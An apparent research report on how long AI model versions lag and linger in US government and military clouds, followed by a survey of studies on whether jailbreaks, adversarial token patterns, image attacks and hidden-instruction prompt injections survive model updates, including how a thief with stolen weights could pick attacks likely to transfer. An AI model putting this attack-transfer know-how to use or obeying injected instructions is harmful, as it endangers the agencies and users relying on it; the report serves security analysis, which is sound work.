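Public announcements are not enough to show that classified networks are now generally up to date. Companies announce arrivals there when they have good news, but they publish no comparable record of the versions they skipped. GPT-5.2 might have been replaced within weeks, or it might have remained the newest OpenAI model in the Top Secret cloud for most of 2026. The announcement gives the date when the model was available, but an agency's applications could have stayed on an older one well after that. Still, a network's classification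 level is a poor predictor of how old its models are.

### ChatGPT Mil

The Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, GenAI.mil, opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. Military Times (2026) reported that it had more than 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, out of some three million military and civilian personnel. A January memorandum made it the mandatory generative AI platform for IL5 work in the Navy and Marine Corps and set an April 30 deadline for commands to move to it. The versions on GenAI.mil largely determine which versions those commands can use.

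On February 9, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that it would join the portal. In mid-June, one of its managers told a conference to expect the launch in "early July", according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026). ChatGPT Mil went live on August 31, 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks later than the company had predicted. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, said the product was accredited for sensitive unclassified information at IL5. The department did not name the underlying model in its press release.

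DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* has the best available answer. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told the outlet that users were getting "5.4 Terra" and would "soon" be able to use GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra is otherwise the name of a GPT-5.6 model, so the source presumably meant GPT-5.4. If so, ChatGPT Mil opened with a version about six months old, 53 days after the public got GPT-5.6.

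It is hard to say how much of the 203 days was spent on authorization, because part of the work was not public. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defense official described an "arduous" process in which DISA builds a separate environment for the product while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. The process also involves finding computing power, keeping track of users and their security conditions, and assembling the data the model will use. Security review and ordinary construction overlap in this work.

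Two facts cast doubt on whether approval of the model itself was the bottleneck. First, GPT-5.4 already had IL5 approval in AWS GovCloud on June 25, 67 days before ChatGPT Mil opened. Second, GPT-5.4 was not yet public when the project was announced in February, so the builders must have chosen it or switched to it later. A long platform review apparently does not fix the model version at the start.

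The time GPT-5.6 Terra takes to replace GPT-5.4 on GenAI.mil will be a more useful measure of the delay for new versions, because the environment already exists. "Soon" suggests weeks, but OpenAI's last prediction for this platform was wrong by two months.

### Causes of delay other than authorization

Even when a new version is available, a government cloud may not have enough computing power for everyone to move to it. AWS limits how much text each customer can send to a model per minute. *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026) reports that on February 12, 2026, AWS raised the default limit in GovCloud 25-fold, to five million tokens per minute, to match its commercial regions. The model had been available there for 94 days. The old limit was therefore 200,000 tokens per minute, enough for a trial but perhaps not for an agency that reads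 thousands of applications a day. Such an agency might have kept using an older version through the winter even though no official had asked it to.

Contracts between companies explain other delays. The table shows a 90-day delay for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but Defense One reports that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 first appeared on Bedrock only in June 2026. GovCloud customers got GPT-5.4 at about the same time as AWS's other customers, and got it first in Kiro, AWS's coding assistant. xAI had signed an agreement to bring its Grok model to GenAI.mil around December 2025, but Grok did not appear there until the day ChatGPT Mil did.

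GPT OSS is the oddest case in the table. Anyone has been able to download the weights of these two OpenAI models since August 2025, so an attacker has no need to steal them. The models took 267 days to reach GovCloud, longer than any closed model in the table except GPT-4, even though AWS didn't need OpenAI to share anything secret. AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced their arrival together with several Nvidia models. All of these models run on Mantle, model-serving software that AWS had only recently installed in GovCloud. The lack of that software may explain the wait better than any approval does.

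Developers can also attach conditions to a model's use. Anthropic classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", which brings extra rules on data retention, safety review and access wherever a customer uses it. An agency with strict rules about who may keep its data could hesitate over those terms even if security approval were complete.

Political disputes can also keep a model out of government systems. In December 2025 Pentagon officials named Claude among the models that would soon join GenAI.mil, but a disagreement with Anthropic over military uses kept it out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, noted its absence when ChatGPT and Grok arrived. Claude versions kept becoming available in GovCloud during the same summer, so their availability there is weak evidence that federal offices were using them.

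The government can also delay a model's public release, which shortens the measured lag without getting the model to agencies any sooner. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* described how OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to users selected by the US government. OpenAI released it broadly on July 9, 2026, after what Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) called a staggered rollout at the government's request. The lags of 46 and 62 days in the table would be longer if counted from the preview. But any federal office among the selected users had the model before the public did.

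### Using newer models outside the government cloud

An office whose data is not too sensitive may be able to avoid these waits. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* on August 4, 2026, that agencies could use GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP certification. That was 26 days after the broad public release and well ahead of both AWS GovCloud and Azure Government.

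Agencies that use AWS can also get new versions on the commercial schedule, as under Microsoft's early arrangement with Azure Government. An application in AWS GovCloud can send requests to a model in a standard US region if the agency's authorization and the sensitivity of the data allow it. In the spring of 2026, AWS's list of approvals, *Amazon Bedrock models*, showed more Claude versions cleared at FedRAMP Moderate in the standard regions than at FedRAMP High in GovCloud.

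To use Opus 4.8 in GovCloud, an administrator must first accept the license in a linked commercial account, because GovCloud has no way to accept it directly. The model's processing still stays inside GovCloud, as AWS (2026) explains in its July newsletter, so a government office still depends on which versions AWS has installed there.

Google has a smaller gap between public and government releases because, according to the compilation of release dates, it has no separate government cloud and serves both groups of customers from the same approved platform. Gemini 1.0 Pro still did not have a FedRAMP approval that covered Gemini specifically until March 2025, about 15 months after its release, but Gemini 2.0 Flash became available to agencies within about four months of its release. GenAI.mil is an exception, since its edition of Gemini has additional security functions and the dates of its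 model updates are not public.

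## How long do old versions stay in service in government and in public?

Because V can keep running beside its successor, V's retirement date matters as much as the successor's arrival date. Cloud providers publish many retirement dates, and these are not consistently later for government clouds than for commercial ones. GPT-4.1 is due to stay in Microsoft's government cloud a year longer than in its commercial one, while an early version of GPT-4o left the government cloud six months sooner than the commercial one.

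### Microsoft's rules for Azure Government

Microsoft times retirements from the day a model launches in its commercial cloud. Once a model is "generally available", meaning ready for ordinary business use, Microsoft keeps its weights fixed. It still patches the surrounding software, but the patches don't change the model's outputs, so they wouldn't repair a weakness in the weights. Microsoft closes the model to new customers after 12 months and removes it after 18, after which every request returns an error.

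The retirement date in Azure Government is supposed to match the commercial one, so a model that arrives there six months late gets at most a year of service. Under this rule, a long adoption lag shortens V's time in government rather than shifting the whole period later.

The one exception is that Microsoft promises government customers at least 30 days in which V and its replacement both run in Azure Government, and it extends V if the replacement arrives too late for that. If V is due to retire on June 30 but the replacement doesn't reach Azure Government until September 1, V stays until at least October 1. This is the clearest way for slow authorization to keep an old version in service, although slow installation would have the same effect.

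When V retires, Microsoft automatically moves pay-per-use deployments to the replacement if the same region offers it in the same form. Customers who have reserved computing capacity have to migrate themselves, but in the commercial cloud Microsoft can move a reserved deployment's traffic in 20 to 30 minutes without downtime, so most of the customer's work is probably testing.

Commercial customers can also pin a deployment by turning off automatic upgrades. Neither pinning nor reserved capacity keeps V in service after its retirement date, so an office that forgets to migrate will have a broken application. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model early, with shortened notice, if it finds a security problem, but it doesn't specify whether a theft of the weights would count.

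### The published dates

The table compares each version's last day in a government cloud with its last day in the same company's US commercial cloud. The GPT and o3-mini dates come from several Microsoft schedules. The GovCloud dates for the two Claude Sonnet models come from AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Their commercial dates are for AWS's Northern Virginia region and come from a talk to a Japanese user group by quiver (2025), *JAWS UG AI/ML #32 Amazon BedrockモデルのライフサイクルとEOL対応*. Most of the dates are planned, and some are still in the future.

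| Version | Last day in government cloud | Last day in commercial cloud | Government cloud keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jan 2024) | Feb 15, 2026 | Nov 14, 2025 | 93 days longer |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Mar 31, 2026 | Oct 1, 2026 | 184 days less |
| GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | Oct 1, 2026 | Oct 1, 2026 | Same day |
| o3-mini | Aug 2, 2026 | Aug 2, 2026 | Same day |
| GPT-4.1 | Oct 14, 2027 | Oct 14, 2026 | 365 days longer |
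| GPT-5.1 | May 15, 2027 | May 15, 2027 | Same day |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Sep 10, 2026 | Sep 10, 2026 | Same day |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jul 30, 2026 | Mar 1, 2026 | 151 days longer |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jul 30, 2026 | Apr 28, 2026 | 93 days longer |

GPT-5.1 follows Microsoft's rule exactly, with 18 months of service and the same retirement date in the commercial and government clouds. GPT-4.1, however, launched on April 14, 2025, and was scheduled to retire 18 months later in the commercial cloud but 30 months later in the government cloud. Microsoft's May and June 2026 schedules both gave this government date, so it was not a one-time error. On the same date, Microsoft will also stop serving GPT-4.1 models that commercial customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own data. Someone may have copied the wrong line, or Microsoft may have chosen the same date for both.

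A deliberate extension would make sense, because GPT-4.1 was due to replace an older model in Azure Government. Microsoft planned to retire the last version of GPT-4o on October 1, 2026, and to move commercial customers to GPT-5.1 and government customers to GPT-4.1. It planned to retire GPT-4.1 from the commercial cloud 13 days later. If Azure Government had kept to that date, its customers would have had to change models twice in two weeks.

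Azure Government already had GPT-5.1 by then, but at first Microsoft offered it only in deployments that can send a request to either of the cloud's two regions. An office that kept its processing within one region had nothing newer than GPT-4.1. Microsoft adds new models to single-region deployments last, as older models retire and free up capacity. If this is why GPT-4.1 is staying, the cause is more a hardware shortage than a missing approval, since a newer model was already running in the same cloud. Microsoft may also have changed the date since June, because it brought the GPT-5.6 models to Azure Government in September.

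GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to fit the 30-day promise better. Microsoft scheduled the automatic upgrade to GPT-4.1 mini for January 16, 2026, and kept the old model for exactly 30 more days. Customers whom Microsoft upgraded automatically therefore had it for only 63 days longer than the public, and the last 30 days mattered only to those who switched themselves.

Government customers can also lose a model before some commercial customers do. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft withdrew the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini from every type of government deployment, but in the commercial cloud only from single-region, pay-per-use deployments. Other commercial customers, including those with reserved capacity, could keep them until October.

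Commercial lifespans are getting shorter. Microsoft's June schedule gives GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about 12 months each. GPT-5.2 is due to leave the commercial cloud on December 12, 2026, five months before the older GPT-5.1, so a thief would get more use out of the older model. If Microsoft retires GPT-5.6 from both clouds 12 months after its commercial release, Azure Government customers will have it for only about ten months, because it reached them two months late.

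### Amazon Bedrock's terms

AWS leaves the whole migration to the customer. In *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS promises at least 12 months of service and at least six months' notice of removal for models launched before September 7, 2026. During the notice period, new customers can't start using the model, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. The price may also rise after three months, which gives an agency still using V a reason to migrate quickly.

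AWS kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet in GovCloud for about five months after removing it from Northern Virginia. The commercial date is reliable because Soracom's *Notice of Planned Discontinuation of AI Models Available for AI Actions* told its customers that the service had ended on March 1. A missing approval can't explain the extra five months, because the successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already had FedRAMP High and IL4/5 approval when AWS brought it to GovCloud in July 2025. Agencies therefore had more than a year to move to it.

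AWS may have scheduled a late removal of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from GovCloud because the model arrived there late. If AWS counts its promised 12 months separately for GovCloud, it could not have removed the model before July 10, 2026, a year after it arrived there. AWS set the removal for July 30. Counting this way delays V's retirement by the length of the adoption lag, whereas Microsoft's rule shortens V's time in government. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due to spend 385 days in GovCloud, compared with 428 in Northern Virginia.

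Comparing GovCloud with Northern Virginia also favors the idea of a government delay. AWS kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its London and Mumbai regions until November 13, 2026, which was 106 days after the planned GovCloud removal. It kept Claude 3 Haiku in Canada until November 27, eleven weeks after the model's removal from GovCloud.

A model may also stay in service past its official end date. AWS promises to remove it "on, or soon after" that day. In October 2025, quiver sent a test request to Claude 3 Sonnet in Northern Virginia, 100 days after its official end date, and got a normal answer. A request to the older Claude 2.1 failed. The GovCloud dates for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet are similarly uncertain, since AWS's later list of completed removals omits both.

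The next test will be Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AWS brought to GovCloud in November 2025 (AWS, 2025) and which is due to leave every US commercial region on April 8, 2027. As of November 2026, AWS had set no removal date for GovCloud, and it warned customers that a missing date is not a promise to keep a model indefinitely. If AWS gave the usual six months' notice in December, GovCloud would keep Sonnet 4.5 until June 2027, about two months longer than the commercial regions. But AWS doesn't always give six months. It gave only 34 days' notice before removing Claude 3 Haiku from Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore.

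For newer models, AWS's current *Model lifecycle* page sets the notice period at six months or 45 days. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's own retirement terms and has no minimum period on Bedrock. Under both the old and new terms, a customer may keep using a retired model by private arrangement with the provider. An agency with such an arrangement could run V for years after the published retirement date, and outsiders might never know.

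### Consumer chat apps and pinned deployments

Businesses can keep using a model after its developer removes it from a chat app. People usually think of public AI as constantly updated because of chat apps, where the developer chooses the default model and can change it overnight. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. A business customer then asked on Microsoft's support forum whether its product, which ran on one of these models, was about to stop working (Microsoft, 2026). It wasn't, because the ChatGPT date didn't apply to Azure, and OpenAI had made no immediate change to its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.

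An application that uses an API can request a dated version by name and keep getting it until the provider shuts it down, sometimes years later. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the last day for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was 40 months old by then. The same notice covered the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Azure Government had stopped serving 250 and 206 days before that date, respectively.

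If OpenAI's own API and AWS's foreign regions count as public deployments, at least six of the nine versions in the table were due to leave the government cloud before their last public deployment ended. A bank whose application was pinned to one version could easily have been running an older model than the grants agency.

The length of the government delay depends on which public service is used for comparison. GPT-4.1 was due to leave Microsoft's commercial cloud eight months after it left ChatGPT, and to leave Azure Government a year after that. Measured against ChatGPT alone, the government delay would be 20 months, but eight of those months apply equally to any business that pinned the version.

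Retirement dates for the same model can differ as much between two public clouds as between a public cloud and a government one. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* notes that companies offering Claude on their own platforms set their own retirement dates. Microsoft scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 to leave its commercial platform on October 19, 2026, nearly six months before AWS's date for the same model.

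Business customers who want a fast-changing model can buy previews of the models used for chat from Microsoft, which replaces them whether or not the customer is ready. One preview, GPT-5.3 chat, came out on March 3, 2026 and was due to be replaced by a newer version on June 29, after 118 days. Azure Government offers no preview models, so an agency there can't choose this faster schedule.

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal works more like a consumer app, at least for now. A US official told DefenseScoop in September 2026 that the portal had no API access, so staff couldn't build applications pinned to a particular version. Staff use whichever versions the portal runs, and those could change for everyone at once.

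### Classified clouds and agencies' own machines

No public schedule shows when models leave the Secret and Top Secret clouds. AWS's retirement tables list GovCloud separately but omit its classified regions, and Microsoft's government schedule covers only Azure Government. When AWS announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its Top Secret cloud, it promised more launches during 2025 but gave no end date for the model. AWS could have retired it along with the GovCloud copy in July 2026, or an intelligence agency could still be using it.

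Old models may stay in service longer on these networks, because cleared staff have to remove them on site and a customer with a sensitive system may negotiate its own terms. But GPT-5.2 reached Microsoft's classified clouds within about five weeks, and a customer that gets new models that quickly might also drop old ones quickly.

Models on an agency's own machines have no retirement date unless the agency sets one. This applies mainly to models with openly published weights, which their developers can't recall. Microsoft lists no retirement date for the larger GPT OSS model even in its commercial cloud. No public record shows how long agencies keep their own copies in service, so any estimate is a guess. An agency might also fine-tune such a model on its own data, and the resulting weights, unlike the published ones, would be worth stealing.

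### The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

The Pentagon has publicly described one large replacement of models on classified networks. It began as a contract dispute over terms Anthropic wanted, which barred the use of Claude for certain kinds of mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the software for "all lawful purposes". Around the end of February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began moving its classified systems to other companies' models.

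On September 10, more than six months later, the department's research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, estimated that "about 90%" of the work had moved. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Maven, the military's main AI system for analyzing intelligence and selecting targets, had switched months earlier, along with other work by its maker, Palantir. Michael also called relying on a single model a mistake.

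Anthropic was still challenging the designation in a federal appeals court when Michael spoke, and Vincent reported that he expected a ruling within a month or two. It is unclear whether the last tenth of the work moved by the end of September.

Six months is a long time for a customer that had been directly ordered to leave and strongly wanted to. An ordinary upgrade from V to its successor would probably be faster, since in this case the department had to bring in other companies' models and adapt applications built around Claude. Maven's early switch suggests that even a heavily used classified system can change models fairly quickly when its owners prioritize the work. Michael did not say how much of the six months was spent on authorization.

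The order may even have kept an old version in use on the systems that moved last. Offices had little reason to install and test a new Claude model on a system that was about to lose Claude, so they could have spent the summer on the version they had in February.

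## Does an attack built on one version still work on the next?

Staying on version V is more dangerous than upgrading only if the upgrade would have weakened the attack. Upgrades vary widely in how much they do this. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reran 2,679 hidden-instruction attacks on 15 models. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. By contrast, one jailbreak that got the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to answer every question still got the June version to answer 96% of them.

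### What an update can change

A developer can keep V's weights and change the filters on the model's inputs and outputs. It can also keep the *base model*, the result of the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, and redo the shorter training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The most expensive option is to train a new base model. Developers often combine these changes, and customers can't tell from a new version number which ones the developer made.

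Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define success differently. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. One kind of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when another model judged the same attacks by a stricter standard. Comparing two versions within one study is much more reliable.

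An attack can also fail when it is repeated on the same model. Dziemian and colleagues included each attack's original target in their reruns, and many attacks failed there the second time. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The success rate after an update is therefore best compared with the success rate of repeat attempts on the old version, not with 100%.

### The 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

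The GPT-3.5 result comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), an early comparison of dated versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou collected 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, wrapped each one in a role-play prompt that was the most popular prompt on a public jailbreak site, and labeled the answers by hand. GPT-3.5 hardly improved between March and June, but the share of questions GPT-4 answered fell from 78% to 31%.

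*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) followed GPT-3.5 for longer, using a set of hand-written jailbreaks.

| Attack | Model | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One popular role-play prompt | GPT-4 | 78% | 31% | Not tested |
| One popular role-play prompt | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 96% | Not tested |
| Set of hand-written jailbreaks | GPT-3.5 | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |

After eight months, the hand-written jailbreaks kept about two thirds of their original success rate. New attacks that the same researchers prepared for each version succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three. The updates had weakened the old attacks without making GPT-3.5 hard to attack. Someone who can query the successor can build new attacks against it, but a thief who has only the stolen copy of V depends on the old attack still working.

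*JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested a collection of attacks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, all but one became less effective as OpenAI updated the model. Results on GPT-4 were steadier. At the time, the name GPT-4 pointed to the June 2023 version, so the attacks may have kept working because the weights stayed the same, as they do in a deployment pinned to one version.

OpenAI did not explain what it had changed in these versions. The figures show that old attacks can lose their effectiveness within months, but not whether new filters or new training caused this.

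### New filters around the same weights

A new filter can stop an attack while V stays in service. The closest thing to a test of this is *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts shared online. Prompts from the largest communities worked about equally well on the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 but lost their effect on the November version. The November version still refused when the researchers replaced the harmful requests in the prompts with harmless ones, such as asking for the sum of 1 and 1. They therefore suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the jailbreak text itself.

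If so, the safeguard was incomplete, because three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time. The November version may also have had different weights, so the study can't isolate the filter's effect.

The provider can change the filters without replacing V, so an office with an old model may have newer defenses. A thief who has only the weights can't test an attack against the new filters. Providers publish the version dates of the models in their government clouds but say much less about how current the filters there are.

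### New training on the same base model

The mildest retraining anyone has tested changed only the order of the training examples. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took two copies of each of 75 small base models and gave both copies the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. This produced 150 models with one billion weights each. They then sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model 20 times and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

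Two models with the same base had almost identical weaknesses. After correcting for chance variation, their failure rates across the prompts had a correlation of 0.984, where 1 is a perfect match. Even so, only 75.0% of the jailbreaks that worked at least nine times in ten on one model did so on the other. A prompt can fall below that threshold because of a small change in the model or because of chance in 20 attempts.

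Real updates change more than the order of the examples. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained each of eight open models further on five sets of data, covering general instructions, mathematics and programming. They compared attacks prepared directly on the retrained models with attacks prepared on the original and carried over. A carried-over attack counted as a success only if it worked on both models. The table gives average success rates for attacks that use exact patterns of tokens, which look like nonsense to a person, and for attacks that use readable text.

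| Original model | Exact pattern, prepared on retrained model | Exact pattern, carried over | Readable text, prepared on retrained model | Readable text, carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 15.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 47.0% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 100.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 82.0% | 52.4% |
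| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 89.4% | 60.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 53.6% | 28.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 87.4% | 50.4% |
| Average | 49.8% | 21.9% | 60.3% | 37.3% |

After retraining, these attacks were roughly half as successful as they would have been with direct access to the new model, but they were not designed to survive retraining. Tan and colleagues also tested an attack that was designed to survive it, which succeeded between 62.6% and 89.0% of the time, depending on the original model. When they added a further round of training on human preferences, its success fell by 5 to 13 percentage points. A thief who expects V's successor to share V's base model could therefore design an attack to survive the update.

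The retraining in these experiments mostly taught the models new tasks. A developer preparing V's successor would usually also add new safety training, probably including examples of recent attacks, so attacks may succeed less often after a real upgrade than they did in these experiments.

### A newly trained base model

Chang and colleagues also measured the effect of a new base model, using three for each mixture of training data. With a different base model trained on the same data, the correlation between two models' failure rates fell from 0.984 to 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779. A reliable jailbreak stayed reliable 60.9% of the time on a new base model trained on the same data, and 58.7% when the data also differed.

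The most effective attack changed more often. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the best one on a given model was still the best after new safety training in 67% of pairs, but after new base training in only 27%. A thief who prepared only one attack on V might find it mediocre on the successor, while another from the same collection still worked well.

The loss in effectiveness on a new version looks much smaller if the attacker doesn't need every attempt to work. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that broke one model most often and tried them on a model with a newly trained base. Those prompts broke the second model about 93% as often as the first. Many that were nearly certain to work on the first model were only likely to work on the second, which matters much less to an attacker who can try twenty times than to one who can try once.

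The researchers also repeated one base model's training from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. Tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out calculations still gave the new model noticeably different weaknesses, hardly closer to the original's than those from an ordinary new training run. Someone who steals a laboratory's exact training recipe therefore can't use it to recreate V's particular weaknesses, so the weights themselves are more useful for this purpose.

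Two separately trained models can turn out very alike. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared all 380 ordered pairs among 20 open models, using 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They also gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts, checked which ones it represented internally as close neighbors, and measured the similarity of two models by how much their lists of neighbors overlapped. They tested how well an attack's average strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed at least once in ten tries on another.

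No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so low similarity doesn't guarantee safety. Angell and colleagues then trained three models to imitate the harmless answers of another company's model. Each became more similar to the model it imitated, and attacks transferred better between the two. If a developer trains V's successor partly on V's answers, a common way to pass on skills, the successor may keep some of V's weaknesses even if it has a new base model.

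A thief can test attacks on V privately and without limit, discard those that work only occasionally, and keep the strongest, which are also the most likely to work on the next version.

### Successive commercial versions

The Gemini comparison is the most relevant to the grants agency, because it used hidden instructions and full-sized commercial models. Dziemian and colleagues collected the attacks in a public contest with 464 participants. The scenarios included assistants that read e-mail, write software or operate a web page. In most of them, an attack had to make the model take a harmful action without revealing it in its final answer. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the contest, so nobody had designed the attacks for it.

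The drop from 45% to 16% still doesn't isolate how many of V's attacks work on the next version, because both Gemini models were tested on the whole collection, including attacks that participants had first used successfully on other companies' models. An attack designed on Gemini 2.5 Pro might have done better or worse than average on its successor.

How well an attack transfers depends heavily on which model it was built to beat. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten the much less resistant Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5. Most attacks on V will probably fail on its successor if the successor is considerably more resistant, but if it is less resistant, upgrading may give little protection even against old attacks.

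Some attacks do carry over to stronger models in the same family. Attacks that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar weaknesses in an earlier contest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 3.5 Sonnet in AWS GovCloud, so an office that moved between them in 2025 may have gained less protection than one would expect from a newer version.

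That earlier contest also shows why one attack's survival rate can be misleading. The organizers kept 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest. A single attempt got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the test scenarios, depending on the model. For most models, ten attempts were enough in nearly all scenarios. An attacker with a varied collection of attacks can therefore still have one that works after an update blocks most of them.

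Newer commercial models are generally harder to jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) reports this for 11 methods tested on four Llama and eight GPT models, with the clearest improvement within each family. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports an exception. It tested three Claude models with two kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and the attacks succeeded most often on the newest model, Fable 5.1, at 8.19%, compared with 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

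The attacking model was newer in the tests on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. Fable 5 also replied to only 56.1% of attacks, compared with 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Still, one-step persuasion succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, a large difference even among the attacks that both models answered.

Franco generated new attacks for each model, so the success rates don't measure whether attacks transfer from one model to the next. The topics on which attacks succeeded are more useful. Requests about phishing and ransomware succeeded 26.7% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of requests succeeded. An office that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 could have escaped many old attacks while becoming easier to attack in new ways. The move would protect it well against a thief who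 has only the old weights, but poorly against someone who can study the new model.

### Readable attacks and exact patterns

An attack can depend on what a text means or on the exact form of an input. A false instruction in a farmer's letter works because the model treats it as an instruction to follow, so the writer can change most of the words and keep the effect. An exact pattern of tokens or pixels, which may mean nothing to a person, works because of how one set of weights happens to respond to it. The pattern will probably stop working sooner as versions change, since even small changes to the weights could disrupt that response, while every useful model has to understand instructions.

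The results from Tan and colleagues fit this expectation fairly well. On average, carried-over patterns were 44% as successful as patterns prepared directly on the retrained model, compared with 62% for readable text. Readable text kept more of its success than patterns did on seven of the eight original models, all except the smaller Llama 2. The gap is modest, and many readable attacks also failed.

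Exact patterns once seemed much more durable. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that patterns prepared on open models also worked on others, including commercial ones. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Results were inconsistent across the 13 open models they tested. Patterns did not transfer between the smaller and larger Llama 2 chat models in either direction.

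Part of the reason was that some patterns were weak to begin with, and an update can't do much to weaken a pattern that barely works on V. Patterns prepared on the larger Llama 2 model raised its own rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. Meade and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences resisted patterns much better than models that had only learned to imitate good answers.

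Altered images seem to be at least as sensitive to changes in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), found that attacks partly transferred when a model received more training of the same kind, but not when the training followed a different design. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) also reports that images which defeat an original model often fail after someone retrains all of it. This may be changing, since *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes image attacks that transfer much better. The scanned forms in the grants agency's mail could also carry hidden instructions as readable text, which doesn't depend on exact pixels.

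Readable attacks can also lose effectiveness quickly, especially once they are famous. The role-play prompt that lost most of its effect on GPT-4 in 2023 was readable. Franco tried stock disguises, including well-known role-plays and simple codes, nearly 47,000 times each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They succeeded 0.17% and 0.04% of the time, respectively. Developers can find popular attacks online and train their models to recognize them, so publicity may matter as much as the form of the attack.

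Developers wouldn't know about an attack prepared in secret on stolen weights, whereas they eventually learned of nearly every attack researchers have measured. Dziemian and colleagues even sent each company the attacks on its own models. The measured survival rates may therefore underestimate how often a secret attack would still work on the next version.

### From small models to frontier systems

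The best-controlled experiments used the least realistic models, because Chang and colleagues needed several base models that differed only in chance details of their training, and anyone is unlikely to pay for that at frontier scale. The effect of a new base model was about the same at 150 million, 300 million and one billion weights, which is somewhat reassuring, but frontier models are far larger and receive much more safety training.

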